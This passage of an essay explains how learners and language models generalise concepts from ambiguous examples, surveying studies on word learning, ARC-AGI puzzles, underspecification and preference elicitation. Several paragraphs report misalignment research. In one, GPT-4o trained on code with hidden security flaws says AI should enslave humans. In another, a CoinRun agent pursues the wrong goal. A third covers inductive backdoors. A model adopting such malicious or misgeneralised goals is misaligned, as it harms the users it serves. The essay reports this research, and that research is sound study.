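Models can also apply a new word too broadly. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) showed five models a picture of an object with a made-up name, then an altered version. The models rated from 1 to 7 whether the name could apply to both, and thirty people gave 2,400 ratings on the same scale. Removing parts or bending the shape affected both people's and models' ratings more than changing the colour did. But after ten rounds of removing parts, people's average rating was below 3, while most of the models' averages were still between 4 and 6.

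This is the opposite of the mistake that three-year-olds make with verbs, although it may partly come from a tendency to give high ratings whatever the examples. When shown pairs of entirely different objects, one of the models, Qwen2-VL, still gave 30% of them a rating of 6. A high rating from such a model is poor evidence that it has a broad concept.

Models can also learn a word from sentences alone. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give the example of replacing "ski" with a placeholder in "Susie learned to ski last winter" and "People ski on tall mountains where there's lots of snow". They trained small models on thousands of words hidden this way. Each model practised predicting a new sentence from earlier ones with the same hidden word. In the test, a model read four sentences for each of four new words, then had to decide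 which of those words belonged in another sentence.

A model trained only on transcripts of adults talking to children got 72% right, where guessing would give 25%. Llama-3 8B got 71%, or 79% after the same kind of practice, though it was trained on far more text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, because the wrong answers were arbitrary words, a model could do well by matching topics, such as pairing one sentence about snow with another. Their test could therefore show that a model distinguishes "throw" from "sleep", but it would rarely require the model to distinguish "throw" from "propel".

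Asking a model for a definition shows more about what it has inferred. After reading one sentence in which a disappointed collector calls an antique watch a "swiz", the practised Llama model defined the word as "a thing that is not genuine or authentic". A swiz is a deception or trick, so this definition leaves out the intention to deceive, much as defining "throw" as "propel" leaves out the hand. The error is understandable, because the definition fits the sentence.

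### Puzzles with an unstated rule

ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles released in March 2025, consists entirely of problems of this kind. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares, in which the second grid results from applying some rule to the first. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the next version, people take about 300 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the original 2019 puzzles.

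Suppose a blue shape moves to the right-hand edge in every pair. The puzzle has one correct answer, but the examples fit several rules. The rule could be that shapes move right, that blue shapes move right, or that everything moves until it meets an obstacle. It could even be that these particular grids change this way and all others turn black.

The puzzle-makers deal with this ambiguity by relying on assumptions they expect everyone to share. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) states that the puzzles require only elementary "Core Knowledge", which includes some basic geometry and the idea that the world contains objects. The makers also tested the puzzles on people. When people solve a puzzle, their assumptions have led them to the intended rule.

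In May 2025, OpenAI's model o3 solved 3.0% of the puzzles. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92.5%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, verified the score. Many wrong rules also fit the examples in any puzzle, so to score 92.5% a model must nearly always find a rule that gives the puzzle-makers' answer. This means language models can now make these assumptions.

It is less clear how the models came to share these preferences. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes systems that propose a rule, check it against the examples and revise it until it fits. Checking can't decide between two rules that both fit, so the preference must come from which rules the model proposes first or how it chooses among rules that fit. A model could have acquired that preference from human writing or from practice on similar puzzles. Each puzzle is new, but the format and the kind of knowledge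 the puzzles require have been public since 2019.

A model can also produce a correct grid without having inferred the intended rule. If the new grid contains only blue shapes, "shapes move right" and "blue shapes move right" give the same answer.

Success on the puzzles doesn't carry over directly to verbs, either. Anyone who expects objects and simple geometry can solve a well-made puzzle, whatever language they speak. But Dutch and English divide cutting among verbs differently, and a learner can't work out from its knowledge of objects which kind of language it is learning.

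### Ambiguous examples in training

A model's mistaken guess about the examples in a prompt lasts only as long as the prompt, but a concept learned in training stays in its weights. If the training examples fit several concepts, users may not find out which one the model learned until it faces a situation where those concepts differ.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers of the same design on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. The classifiers scored almost identically on ordinary test photographs, but their scores varied much more on altered ones, such as pixelated images. The researchers also found that networks that look for eye disease in photographs of the retina could do equally well on familiar cameras but differ on a type of camera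 that was missing from their training data.

The rival concepts in the second case were signs of disease that look the same through any camera and signs that depend on the camera. D'Amour and colleagues did not write down the rule that each network had learned, but the networks disagreed, so they cannot all have learned the same one. The differences came from a random number, whereas a learner's assumptions are supposed to determine which concept it learns.

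In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The program received a reward whenever it reached a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the rival concepts "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned exactly the same rewards. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. This is called *goal misgeneralisation* because the program kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal.

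Putting the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels made this much rarer. Those levels worked like Winston's near misses, because reaching the end without the coin no longer earned a reward. In another of their experiments, a program learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it tended to choose the gem, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. The models in Allen and colleagues' experiments tended to favour shape over colour. A designer can't count on a learner to share even a preference as familiar as the one for shape.

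In both of those studies, the rival concepts were about equally broad. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues describe a model that learned something far broader than its examples. They gave GPT-4o further training on about 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The examples fitted both "write insecure code" and "harm people without telling them".

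The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so on those questions. When the researchers changed the requests in the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the malicious answers to unrelated questions disappeared, although the code was the same. The model had apparently responded to what the examples implied about whoever wrote the answers, and a person who secretly sabotages someone's program may well be malicious in other ways.

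The size principle should instead strongly favour the narrower concept, because all 6,000 examples concern code. But the model didn't settle on the broader concept either. Four out of five answers to the selected questions were not malicious, so the training didn't simply select one hypothesis.

The broader trait need not be malicious. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds. The model sometimes answered questions on unrelated subjects as if it were living in the 19th century. The examples fitted both "use these names for birds" and "speak as someone of that period would".

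### Keeping rivals in view and asking about them

A learner that knows it has several hypotheses can ask for help. Suppose a robot has seen a woman and a pitching machine throw balls, which leaves 16 of the conjunctions from the five-feature example. The robot could ask whether bowling a ball counts as throwing. Half of the conjunctions imply that it does, so either answer would eliminate eight. Asking about a pushed box would be less useful, because the expected answer, "no", would eliminate only four. Four questions that each halve the number of remaining conjunctions would leave one.

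People can use the same reasoning to decide what to show a learner next. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared prompts whose examples fitted several rules with prompts whose examples pointed to one. Each prompt contained two, four or eight examples, and the test questions were the same for both kinds. The models answered more accurately when the examples pointed to one rule, and adding more ambiguous examples did not make up the difference. The advantage generally grew with the number of examples.

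*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies this idea to robots that learn a person's preferences from demonstrations of a tabletop task. Another program first identifies which features the demonstrations left open. The robot then asks the person to choose between options that differ in those features, and explains what to pay attention to. In simulations and with real users, this method recovered the person's preferences faster than standard questioning. However, if the other program overlooks a feature, the robot will ask about the wrong ones.

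A learner could find out whether a word means "throw" or "propel" by asking if it applies to kicking a ball, but it has no reason to ask unless it has already thought of "propel".

*HypoSpace* (2025) tested whether language models can think of alternative explanations by giving them observations with many valid explanations and asking them to list as many different ones as they could. In some tests, they had to find every pattern of cause and effect that would produce the results. Most of their explanations fitted the observations, but as the number of valid explanations grew, the models kept repeating a few and missed the rest. The same happened with real genetic data that had more than 100 valid explanations.

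*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) reports that models usually produced hypotheses that explained all the observations, but often not the simplest ones. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may well do better. Still, the tests show that producing one good explanation, which is all most exams require, is a different skill from noticing that there are others.

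### Saying it in words

The most obvious remedy is to tell the learner what the word means. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) calculates how many examples a description can replace in a simple mathematical task. The learner receives *d* numbers, and a hidden rule multiplies each by its own weight and adds the results, plus some random noise. A description gives the approximate weights. If each weight is typically off by τ, the description's precision is *c* = 1/τ².

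1. A learner that has only the description makes an average squared error of *d*/*c*.
2. A learner that starts out knowing almost nothing and sees *t* examples makes an average squared error of *d*/(*t* − *d* − 1).
3. The two are equal when *t* = *c* + *d* + 1.

With five weights and a typical error of 0.1, the description is worth 106 examples. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it belongs to some other task, it is worth fewer than five, however precise it is, because a learner that has seen no examples can't tell whether to trust it. Once the learner has 100 examples to check it against, the description is worth another 83 examples. Combining words and examples is therefore more useful than the value of each alone would suggest.

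The figures don't apply to verbs, because nobody can measure the precision of "propel with the hand" in this way. But Nguyen and colleagues found that language models answering without written reasoning made far too little use of very precise descriptions. With reasoning, most came close to the calculated ideal.

Stating a rule can also make a learner neglect the examples. *Watch and Learn* (2026) trained a model on questions about pictures, with solved examples that demonstrated a rule. When the training questions also stated the rule in words, the model improved less and relied less on the examples. Training that stated the rule and left out the examples raised the average score on five tests only from 59.0 to 61.5, while a model that had to infer the rule from examples scored 76.2. Because these tests required learning from pictures, practice at reading rules would necessarily help less.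 But a learner that will later have to work without definitions should probably get some practice without them.

A definition also has to be interpreted. Most readers of the Random House definition of "throw" don't notice that it covers bowling, because they already know what throwing is. Language models may settle on one reading too quickly. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models trained only to predict text tended to preserve the different readings of an ambiguous sentence, but most models became strongly biased towards one reading after being trained to follow instructions.

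A more careful definition still has to be interpreted. "To send an object through the air by a movement of the hand" excludes bowling only if the learner takes "through the air" to mean "unsupported", which is the problem Siskind found with Miller's definition. A learner who asks what the phrase means will get either more words or an example. A teacher who adds that rolling a ball down a lane doesn't count is settling that case with a negative example.
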